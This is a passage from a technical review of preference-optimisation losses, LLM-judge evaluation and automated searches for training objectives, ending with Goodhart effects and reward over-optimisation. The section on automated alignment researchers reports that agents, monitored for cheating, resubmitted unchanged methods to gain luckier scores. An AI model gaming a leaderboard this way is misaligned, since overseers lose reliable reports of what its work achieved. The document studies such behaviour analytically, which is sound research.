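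Qu and colleagues' downstream results look more favourable to preference optimisation. They ran six standard tests: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for school science, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for resisting popular misconceptions, and GSM8K for mathematics. The table gives some of the results, with the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for comparison.

| Method | Llama3-8B, LC win rate | Llama3-8B, average of six tests | Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, average of six tests | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K |
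|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 6.8 | 62.2 | 49.2 | 72.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 19.2 | 65.7 | 55.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| SimPO | 19.7 | 66.2 | 52.5 | 74.1 | 84.8 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 65.5 | 54.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| R-DPO | 19.5 | 60.5 | 39.6 | 73.1 | 84.2 |
| ORPO | 6.4 | 60.8 | 44.4 | 69.7 | 67.5 |

DPO, SimPO and LSC-DPO all have a higher average score than the SFT checkpoint with both base models, so raising the judge score doesn't have to weaken other abilities. But the gains are uneven across benchmarks. More than half of SimPO's gain on Llama comes from TruthfulQA, where its score rises from 45.5 to 58.5, while its MMLU score barely changes.

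These tests can also reveal damage that the judge misses. On Llama, R-DPO and DPO are nearly tied on AlpacaEval, but R-DPO scores 15 points lower in mathematics. On Qwen the two are almost equal, which suggests a bad setting or an unlucky run on Llama rather than a general flaw in R-DPO. Meng and colleagues reported a similar case, in which SimPO had a large loss in mathematics at a high learning rate.

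The tests are less useful for choosing between good methods. LSC-DPO's LC win rate on Llama is 3.5 points above DPO's, but its average on the six tests is 0.2 lower. On Qwen, its win rate is 4.9 points higher than DPO's, while the averages are practically equal. So the tests neither confirm nor refute the claim that LSC-DPO gives better answers. They only make it unlikely that its higher win rate came with a loss of general ability.

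The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether DPO reduces a model's knowledge. The UltraChat model with DPO in SOS-Bench used nearly the same recipe as DPO on Llama3-8B in the LSC-DPO paper. World knowledge fell by 1.8 points in SOS-Bench, but MMLU rose by 0.6 in the LSC-DPO paper. Pang and colleagues found a drop of 0.4 on MMLU for the DPO model that Meng and colleagues released. DPO can therefore reduce knowledge but does not do so consistently, and the effect may depend on the questions or the training run.

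Pang and colleagues also report that DPO raised the GSM8K mathematics score from 47.5 to 52.5 on Llama but lowered it from 38.5 to 30.5 on Mistral. All their GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, so they may have used only 200 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. A team should run these tests on its own models, with enough questions to distinguish a real change from noise, rather than rely on published results for another model.

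### What such tests miss

A defender of LLM judges can reply that people don't use a chat model to answer multiple-choice questions. In five of the six downstream tests, the usual procedure compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, so the model doesn't write an answer. A method that made answers clearer or more relevant could leave these scores unchanged. On this view, LSC-DPO's equal averages are what we should expect from a method that improves open-ended answers.

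Some evidence supports this. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, while HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers, had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. With only eight models, differences of this size could be due to chance.

The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns similar models. They also tested how well each reward model told correct answers from incorrect ones, using 2,555 questions in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. This accuracy predicted how people rated the DPO-trained copies, but accuracy at predicting human votes was a better predictor. So human votes contain information about open-ended answers that tests of correctness miss. Some of that information concerns style, since accuracy on human votes became slightly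 less predictive when the researchers adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, while accuracy on correct answers remained as predictive as before.

Human votes also suggest that LLM judges exaggerate the gains from preference optimisation. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, its LC win rate rose from 26.0 to 48.2. By the Bradley-Terry conversion used above, the trained model should beat the original about 73% of the time. Frick and colleagues also used ArmoRM to choose training pairs for one of their nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. People rated that copy 1189 and the original 1178, so the copy would win about 52% of the time. Given the margins of error, that gain could be chance. Their best copy, trained on pairs chosen by Athene-RM-70B, would win about 55% of the time. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original.

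This comparison has weaknesses. The human experiment used a newer base model and 8,000 prompts, whereas Meng and colleagues used the much larger UltraFeedback prompt set, and nobody knows how well tuned the DPO runs were. Part of the gap between 73% and 52% must come from the training. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge's score overstates the difference people would notice.

The experiment also indicates roughly how many votes a human check requires. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons, which gave its rating a margin of error of roughly ±10 points. With margins of that size, two models differ significantly if one would beat the other at least 52% of the time. Few research groups can collect that many votes for every candidate, but a group might manage it for two finalists.

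### What happens when a judge is retired

The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo used to judge the original Arena-Hard results has been retired, so nobody can now add a new method to those results under the same conditions. AlpacaEval 2 normally uses the same judge, yet Qu and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores under the official settings. They may have run that evaluation before the retirement, but they give neither a date nor the judge's version, so a reader can't tell which earlier scores are comparable with theirs.

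Lushtaku and colleagues warn that a company can also update a closed model without notice, so the same name may refer to different judges in different months. Such an update is harder to notice than a model's retirement. A method scored after the update would be compared with baselines scored by a different judge.

Comparing a score from a new judge with scores from an old one is never safe. When Li and Xu switched from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, rose from 26.0 to 45.8, which is more than most methods gain by training. Every model therefore has to be scored again with the new judge, which is possible only if the researchers have kept the models or their answers. SimPO and DPO could be re-scored because Meng and colleagues had released their checkpoints. Re-scoring stored answers isolates the effect of the judge better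 than generating new ones, because it rules out differences in templates and decoding.

A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, since anyone can keep a copy. JudgeArena, the software from Lushtaku and colleagues, runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with any such judge. Its default prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each of two answers, A and B, and converts them into the probability that B is better:

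$$P(B \text{ better than } A) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

A lead of five points, for example, gives a probability of 82%. The software can show each pair in both orders. It saves the verdicts with the judge's name, the prompt and the software versions. The scores aren't comparable with published leaderboards because the prompt differs from the original benchmarks' prompts.

An open judge can be as accurate as a closed one. Lushtaku and colleagues measured judges' agreement with human votes by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The open model Gemma-4-31B and the closed Gemini-3.1-Flash both scored 0.17. That is low, but the researchers themselves scored only 0.2 when they judged 200 examples, so much of the disagreement comes from the votes themselves. Gemma-4-31B was also the cheapest judge they tested, at 25 cents per thousand judgments.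 Judging AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in both orders would cost about 40 cents, so a team that has kept the answers can afford a second judge for every candidate.

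## Searching for the training objective automatically

In the comparisons so far, people decided which methods to try, but a program can do this instead. It proposes a loss, trains a model with it, scores the model on a benchmark, and uses the score to choose the next loss. It can test a hundred losses in a few days.

### The search as two nested optimisations

DPO, IPO and the older method SLiC-HF all compute the same quantity for each preference pair, the scaled margin $\beta m$, and pass it through different functions. DPO uses $f(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, IPO a squared error and SLiC-HF a hinge, $\max(0, 1 - z)$. Searching for a new loss can therefore mean searching for a new function $f$:

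$$\text{Inner loop:}\quad \theta_f \approx \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[f(\beta m_\theta)\big]$$

$$\text{Outer loop:}\quad \hat f = \arg\max_{f \in \{f_1, \dots, f_K\}} S(\pi_{\theta_f})$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $S$ the benchmark score and $K$ the number of losses tried. The inner loop finds the minimum only approximately, because training starts from the SFT checkpoint, stops after a fixed number of steps and depends on a random seed. In the outer loop, each new loss $f_{k+1}$ depends on the earlier losses and their scores.

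Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work for the outer loop because the score comes from sampled answers and a judge's verdicts, so it can't be differentiated with respect to the loss. Each evaluation also requires a full training run. Search programs instead propose losses and test them. They differ mainly in how they generate proposals and what they use as $S$.

In machine learning terms, $D$ is the training set and the benchmark used to compute $S$ is a validation set. A fair estimate of $\hat f$'s quality requires a third measurement that neither loop has used.

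### How GPT-4 proposed losses in DiscoPOP

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the losses as Python code. The code receives four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under the model in training and under the reference model, and returns a loss. GPT-4 first saw the code and MT-Bench scores of existing losses, including DPO (7.89), the hinge loss (7.88) and IPO (7.84). Each round then had four steps:

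1. GPT-4 explains its reasoning, names a new loss and writes the code.
2. The program checks that the code runs and returns one value per pair. If it doesn't, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
3. The program trains a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new loss. The SFT checkpoint, the roughly 7,000 preference pairs, the learning rate and $\beta = 0.05$ stay the same throughout.
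4. GPT-4 grades the trained model's answers on MT-Bench, and the average goes back into the conversation as the loss's "fitness".

Lu and colleagues tested about 100 losses this way. Each training run took half an hour on eight A100 processors, so the whole search took about 50 hours.

In one logged run, GPT-4 added a margin to DPO's loss, then mixed DPO with the hinge loss, then borrowed an idea from object detection. It sometimes misread the scores. After the first margin loss scored 7.71, GPT-4 wrote that this loss had beaten the hinge loss and IPO, which had both scored higher. Receiving the scores probably still helped, since in a smaller experiment on losses for image classification, the search did worse without them.

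The log also contains an accidental measurement of the noise in MT-Bench scores. The first margin loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(m - 0.1))$, and with $\beta = 0.05$ this shifts DPO's argument by only 0.005. Training with it is practically the same as training with DPO, yet the resulting model scored 7.71 and the DPO model scored 7.89. A publicly released model trained with DPO on the same recipe scored 7.81. These three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best loss in the search scored 7.98, which is 0.09 above the better of the two DPO models. If all 100 losses had been as good as DPO, the best score should have been about 8.0 by luck. MT-Bench was therefore too noisy to show that any of the new losses improved on DPO.

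### A blend of logistic and exponential losses

The loss that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP is a weighted mixture of DPO's logistic loss and an exponential loss. GPT-4 had called it the log ratio modulated loss (LRML). With $z = \beta m$ and $\tau = 0.05$, it is

$$f(z) = \big(1 - \sigma(z/\tau)\big)\,\log(1 + e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\, e^{-z}.$$

The weight $\sigma(z/\tau)$ is one half at the start of training, when $m = 0$. If the model comes to favour the rejected answer, the weight falls towards zero and the loss approaches DPO's. If it comes to favour the preferred answer, the weight rises towards one and the loss approaches the exponential loss, which puts more weight than DPO on pairs the model already orders correctly. At $m = 20$, for example, the exponential loss gives a pair a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.27 under DPO. By $m = 60$ the two are almost equal.

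Between these two regimes, the loss rises as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.05$, this happens between a local minimum at $m = -2.37$ and a local maximum at $m = 1.44$. Every pair starts at $m = 0$, inside this range, so the first training steps push the model towards the rejected answers. Pairs can leave the range quickly because an answer's log-probability is a sum over many tokens. Still, of the four losses for which Lu and colleagues plotted accuracy on held-out preference pairs, LRML produced the lowest.

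They suggest that the dip might catch mislabelled or ambiguous pairs. In a test on film reviews, 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the two turning points, and the reviews in those pairs were much closer in sentiment than average. But pairs below the minimum seem to be almost as close. (The table lists their small average difference under the pairs above the maximum, which can't be right, because the figures would then be inconsistent with the overall average.) The simpler explanation is that models tend to misorder pairs whose answers are nearly equal, whatever loss they are trained with.

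The dip causes trouble when $\beta$ changes. In the same film-review test, training failed at $\beta = 0.01$ and below, and at 2.5 and above. At 0.01, the rising stretch runs from $m = -11.9$ to 7.2, five times as wide as at 0.05, and the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews instead of positive ones. The search used only $\beta = 0.05$, so this weakness could not have lowered a loss's score. Because $\beta$ is the setting that most affects DPO, a team adopting DiscoPOP would need to test it especially carefully.

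### DiscoPOP on tasks outside the search

Lu and colleagues kept seven losses from the search and tested them on three further tasks. The first was AlpacaEval 2. The second was summarising Reddit posts, with new training on Reddit preference pairs and win rates against the human-preferred summaries. The table gives their results for four of the seven losses and for DPO, with standard errors:

| Loss | MT-Bench (search) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Summaries, raw |
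|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, public model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |

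DBAQL, which won the search, scored below DPO on the other two benchmarks. Across all seven losses, the rank correlation between the MT-Bench score and the LC win rate is 0.14. Seven losses is a small sample, but we would expect a correlation this low if the MT-Bench differences were mostly noise.

DiscoPOP beats Lu and colleagues' own DPO model by 2.0 points on both AlpacaEval win rates, but on the LC win rate it is level with the public DPO model (14.78 against 14.73). The two DPO models differ by 1.9 points, so DiscoPOP's lead is about the same size as the difference between two training runs with the same loss. On summaries, DiscoPOP scores slightly below DPO.

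Lu and colleagues describe one lead as significant, that of DiscoPOP over DPO in LC win rate against the SFT checkpoint's answers (65.18 ± 0.32 versus 63.34 ± 0.30). Those standard errors are probably much too small. For the summaries, the reported standard error of the LC win rate is 0.00, which is impossible with 694 prompts. The regression in that test had no term for the difficulty of each prompt, so it predicted the same corrected win rate for all of them. The reported error apparently measures only how much these predictions vary between prompts and ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The raw win rates against the SFT checkpoint, 79.27 ± 1.24 for DiscoPOP and 78.72 ± 1.26 for DPO, show no clear difference.

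The remaining task was to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations. At $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.1, DiscoPOP achieved slightly higher reward than DPO for a similar distance from the reference model.

This is the only one of the three tests without a GPT-4 judge. GPT-4 graded MT-Bench during the search, GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 judged the summaries with a different judging prompt. The AlpacaEval and summary results therefore show whether a loss does well on new prompts, but they can't rule out that it suits GPT-4's judging biases.

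Lu and colleagues also used these tests to choose the winner, which they named DiscoPOP. They picked LRML, which came sixth of the seven losses on MT-Bench, for its consistent results and unusual shape. By the usual definition, these tests were therefore not fully held out for DiscoPOP. PADLL would have been as reasonable a choice. It is DPO's loss multiplied by 0.9 when the margin is positive and by 0.45 when it is negative, and it beats LRML on all four measures in the table.

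### A search with a known reward

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) avoided the judge by searching in a simulator. In their main task, a four-legged robot that has already learned to walk must now walk without using one leg. The simulator calculates a reward for every attempt, so the outer loop optimises true quality with no judge bias. An agent trained directly on this reward scores 3,900, while the original walker scores 1,700.

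They generated 1,280 pairs of recorded walks and used the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards to label the better walk in each pair. They also made versions of the data that imitate common faults in real data. One had walks of mixed quality, with many pairs comparing two similar walkers, and others had some labels flipped.

Their losses come from a family with a fixed form. For a preferred walk $y_w$ and a rejected walk $y_l$, training maximises

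$$\psi\big(\pi(y_w)\big) + \lambda\, g\Big(u\big(\pi(y_w)\big) - u\big(\pi(y_l)\big)\Big),$$

where $\psi$, $g$ and $u$ are increasing functions. If $\psi$ is the logarithm, $g$ is $\log \sigma$ and $u$ is the log-odds, this is ORPO. A second version of the family has a reference model and includes DPO. Alfano and colleagues represented each function by a small neural network, so a long list of numbers, $\zeta$, determines the whole loss.

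An evolution strategy then improves $\zeta$. It draws random changes $\varepsilon$, adds and subtracts each one, and trains an agent with every resulting loss. If $F$ is the average reward and $\delta$ the size of the changes, the estimated direction of improvement is the average of

$$\frac{F(\zeta + \delta\varepsilon) - F(\zeta - \delta\varepsilon)}{2\delta}\,\varepsilon.$$

Each step used 128 random changes, which meant training 256 agents and scoring each on 100 walks. Training and scoring that many agents is practical for a simulated robot but hardly practical for a language model.

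The table gives the average reward of 25 newly trained agents, with standard errors. Alfano and colleagues tuned the existing methods for each dataset but kept the settings of the discovered losses fixed, so tuning did not give the discovered losses an advantage.

| Loss | Clean labels | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3287 ± 62 | 2344 ± 40 | 2733 ± 45 | 2049 ± 33 |
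| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 2766 ± 89 | 3082 ± 80 | 1519 ± 140 |
| SimPO | 3683 ± 78 | 3117 ± 185 | 2314 ± 752 | −3828 ± 341 |
| Found on mixed-quality data | 3560 ± 333 | 3627 ± 79 | 3371 ± 410 | 2681 ± 251 |
| Found on data with 30% flipped | 3931 ± 69 | 3244 ± 55 | 3834 ± 82 | 3417 ± 82 |

The loss found on the noisiest data beats DPO by a wide margin on all four datasets, including three that weren't used to find it. This evidence is much stronger than DiscoPOP's because the gains are many times their standard errors and come from fresh training runs scored by the true reward. However, all four datasets involve the same robot and task.

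### From the robot to language models

The discovered losses did not transfer to language models. Those with a fixed $g$ were close relatives of CPO and performed like it. Those with a learned $g$ had performed best on the robot task but did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues think these losses had overfitted to the robot task, whose data cover the possible behaviours far more densely than preference pairs cover the possible answers. An outer loop can therefore choose a loss that fails on other tasks, even if it has a perfect measure of quality.

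The best losses on the robot kept widening the gap between the two answers after the model already favoured the right one, and a term for imitating the preferred answer protected against flipped labels. They carried these ideas over to a hand-designed loss, TA-MPO, which starts as SFT and gradually turns into SimPO. The weight on the SimPO part is $\alpha(t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over training, and they tried three schedules for it.

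They tested it on AlpacaEval's prompts with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. The last three columns below are raw win rates against GPT-4 for two base models and two sets of preference pairs, DPO Mix and Capybara.

| Method | Robot, clean labels | Robot, mixed quality | Gemma-7B, DPO Mix | Gemma-7B, Capybara | Mistral-7B, DPO Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 2766 ± 89 | 30.7 ± 1.6 | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 32.8 ± 1.6 |
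| TA-MPO, $\alpha = t$ | 3577 ± 45 | 2730 ± 63 | 31.5 ± 1.6 | 34.2 ± 1.7 | 39.6 ± 1.7 |
| TA-MPO, $\alpha = t^2$ | 3625 ± 49 | 3088 ± 69 | 27.8 ± 1.6 | 33.4 ± 1.7 | 36.6 ± 1.7 |
| TA-MPO, $\alpha = \sigma(20(t - 0.75))$ | 3352 ± 57 | 2256 ± 44 | 35.4 ± 1.7 | 39.4 ± 1.7 | 41.6 ± 1.7 |

With the last schedule, TA-MPO leads DPO by 4.7, 1.5 and 8.8 points. Much of this lead comes from length, as the corresponding differences in length-controlled (LC) win rate are −1.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points. The baselines also had little tuning. For instance, SimPO ran with $\beta = 0.05$, while Meng and colleagues searched values of 2.0 and above.

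The three schedules also rank differently on the robot and on language models. On the robot, $t^2$ is the best and the late switch to SimPO the worst, both on these two datasets and on the two noisy ones, but on language models the order is exactly reversed in every column. A team that picked its schedule in the simulator would have chosen $t^2$, which loses to DPO in two of the three language-model comparisons. Alfano and colleagues conclude that their insights transfer. Adding an SFT term to SimPO did help on one of two datasets in a separate test, which supports their conclusion for the general idea, but the results don't show that the simulator can rank specific methods.

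### Recent searches and what they held out

Several systems from 2026 run the same kind of outer loop but don't target a chat benchmark. Most of them search for reinforcement-learning methods and score them on tasks with checkable answers, so judge bias has little effect on the score. The scores are still noisy, and the search can still overfit to the chosen problems.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system in which Gemini 3 Pro proposes changes to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. POISE trained a small mathematics model with each of 64 algorithms, including GRPO itself, and recorded each result and the likely reasons for it. A weighted average over six mathematics tests guided the search. The best algorithm raised that average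 from 47.8 to 52.5.

The program chose among algorithms using the same average that Xia and colleagues report, so nothing was held out from the search. They call their results "held-out", but this is true only in the sense that the models did not train on the test problems. Most of the gain also comes from a single test, AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. The share solved within 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, and those five extra problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained.

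Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) used a stricter design and got a more modest result. In *Beyond KL Divergence*, they used an evolution strategy like Alfano's to find a replacement for the KL penalty in a version of GRPO. They divided a set of school mathematics problems into 5,978 for training, 1,495 for scoring candidates in the search and 1,319 for the final test. The search took 180 training runs. The penalty it found scored 85.5% on the mathematics test, compared with 85.1% for a randomly initialised penalty of the same form, and 60.8% compared with 60.1% on programming problems. A simple penalty designed by hand reached 86.7% in mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark used in neither training nor the search, the searched penalty scored 60.7% and the ordinary KL penalty 62.1%. Yuan and colleagues doubt that the search is worth the computation, although it made results more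 consistent between training seeds.

*LLMZERO*, a system from Amazon, searches for training schedules without changing the loss. A language model studies the training curves, then decides which settings to change and which saved checkpoint to continue from. For each of four tasks, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 500 validation examples to guide the search and 500 separate examples to test the run with the best validation score. That run's test score was higher than grid search's on every task, including 42.6% against 39.0% on questions about biology papers and 58.5% against 53.0% on general science. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the agreement across tasks is more convincing than any one gap. Because the test questions come from the same datasets as the validation questions, testing on them can detect settings that scored well by chance, but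 not a strategy that works only on that kind of question.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has the most elaborate separation between search and test. Five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks. They read the literature, wrote training code and shared results on a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. The agents could choose any training method, and when the fault was power seeking, 95% of their proposals were forms of preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

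Three to five benchmarks guided the search for each fault. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on another gets 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.63. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, it gets zero. This makes it hard to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly reduced knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

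Each fault also had a hidden benchmark that the agents never saw, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge turned it into a validation set. The final test used larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and Petri, a tool that stages multi-turn conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods worked on the larger models and improved scores on Petri in almost every setting. Petri and some of the search benchmarks use LLM judges, so the final test is largely, but not completely, separate from the search.

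Anthropic's announcement instead highlights the result for deception, where the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents could keep trying. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The results from the hidden benchmark and Petri are better evidence that the methods work.

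Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of the resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri scores guided this search, so the 65% is a validation score and may be too high for the same reason as the deception figure.

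## Whether automated search makes overfitting to the judge worse

A search program can test far more candidates than a team would train by hand, so it has more chances to find a better method, but also one that the judge overrates. The winner's score could then overstate its quality by a growing margin. This would mislead anyone who reads the results table, but the team would still end up with a better model if its true quality kept rising. If true quality fell instead, the team would have done better to stop the search earlier.

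### When the gap grows but quality still improves

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus the judge's bias towards it, and the benchmark has enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible. If quality and bias are independent and normally distributed across $K$ candidates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Because quality and bias have equal variance, on average half of this lead comes from quality and half from bias.

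| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubles the gap between score and quality, from 1.1 to 2.3, which makes the score more misleading. But the true gain also doubles, so the chosen model is better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, quality's share of the lead is the shrinkage factor $B$, with judge bias in place of noise. For closely matched methods, with a spread of 1.5 points in quality and 2 points in bias, that share is 36%. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 then adds 4.3 points to the winner's score and 1.5 points to its quality. A hundred times as much training is a lot for 1.5 points, and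 the results table would make the improvement look nearly three times as large.

### When a larger search picks a worse model

The normal distribution makes extreme biases very rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100 has a quirk that adds 10 to its score without improving its answers, with everything else unchanged. A search over 10 candidates has a 10% chance of including such a candidate, and the winner's true quality averages 1.0. With 100 candidates, the chance rises to 63%. If the search includes a candidate with the quirk, that candidate wins however bad it is, so the winner's average true quality falls to 0.8. With 1,000 candidates, the average recovers to 1.1 because about ten have the quirk and the search picks the best-scoring of those. This is still less than half the 2.3 reached when biases were normally distributed.

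Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They keep only what scores above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the average quality of what remains falls back to the overall average. This happens because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality combined with a moderate error.

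For example, suppose the chance that the bias exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-3}$. The average quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold $t$ is then roughly $3/t$, or 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.1 at 30. If the bias has a light enough tail, average quality instead rises without limit as the threshold increases, provided quality has no upper bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They too find that the tail of the error matters. Selecting for a high total of quality and bias can make the chosen candidates worse than average only if the two are related, for example because the most overrated candidates also tend to produce bad answers.

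Measurement error can undo the benefit of selection even if it averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the measure is exact for very good and very bad options but erratic for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre options whose errors happen to raise their scores. A judge that scores excellent answers reliably but ordinary ones inconsistently would have this flaw.

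It is unclear how heavy the tail of a chat judge's bias is. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so the theorem about ever-higher thresholds doesn't apply literally. Large outliers exist, such as the constant irrelevant answer with its length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, but people designed that answer to fool the judge, and training on ordinary preference pairs is unlikely to produce it. When Kwa and colleagues used a reward model to score 16,000 answers from Llama-7B-chat, the scores were approximately normal. This is mildly reassuring, although the spread of rewards over single answers may differ a lot from the spread of judge bias over trained models.

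### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can make it diverge from the goal. All four can occur when a program chooses training methods by a judge's score.

Regressional Goodhart is the normal case worked through above. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error, and no choice of measure avoids this entirely. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, this effect makes a larger search less efficient but never harmful.

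Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaEval against human votes on ordinary chat models. A search may find a loss that produces a model that writes unlike any of these, and the judge may agree less with people about its responses.

In causal Goodhart, the optimiser changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, good answers often contain lists, but a loss that makes a model put lists in every answer raises the score without improving the content.

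Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with different goals who acts on the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this. In 2026, some of Anthropic's automated researchers did a mild version of it by resubmitting unchanged methods to get a luckier score, which deliberately worsened an ordinary regressional effect.

### Over-optimisation in the inner loop

There is much more evidence about the inner loop than about the outer one. Gao and colleagues needed to measure true quality at every stage of training, but human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

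They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks one. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising. These formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its prediction in a run up to $n = 60{,}000$.

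Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave better gold scores. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so making the language model larger did not increase over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal errors can't explain it. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that error and quality are probably dependent. The open reward models they tested seem light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause a decline. This suggests that the harmful kind of dependence occurs in practice, which matters for the outer loop.

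Choosing the best of 100 losses is much weaker optimisation than best-of-100 sampling, because it makes one choice for all 805 AlpacaEval prompts together, whereas best-of-$n$ makes a separate choice for every prompt. The curves show that optimising against a learned measure can lower quality, but they can't be used to calculate how many losses a search may test before that happens. The gold model was also only a substitute for people, so any faults it shared with the proxies remained hidden.

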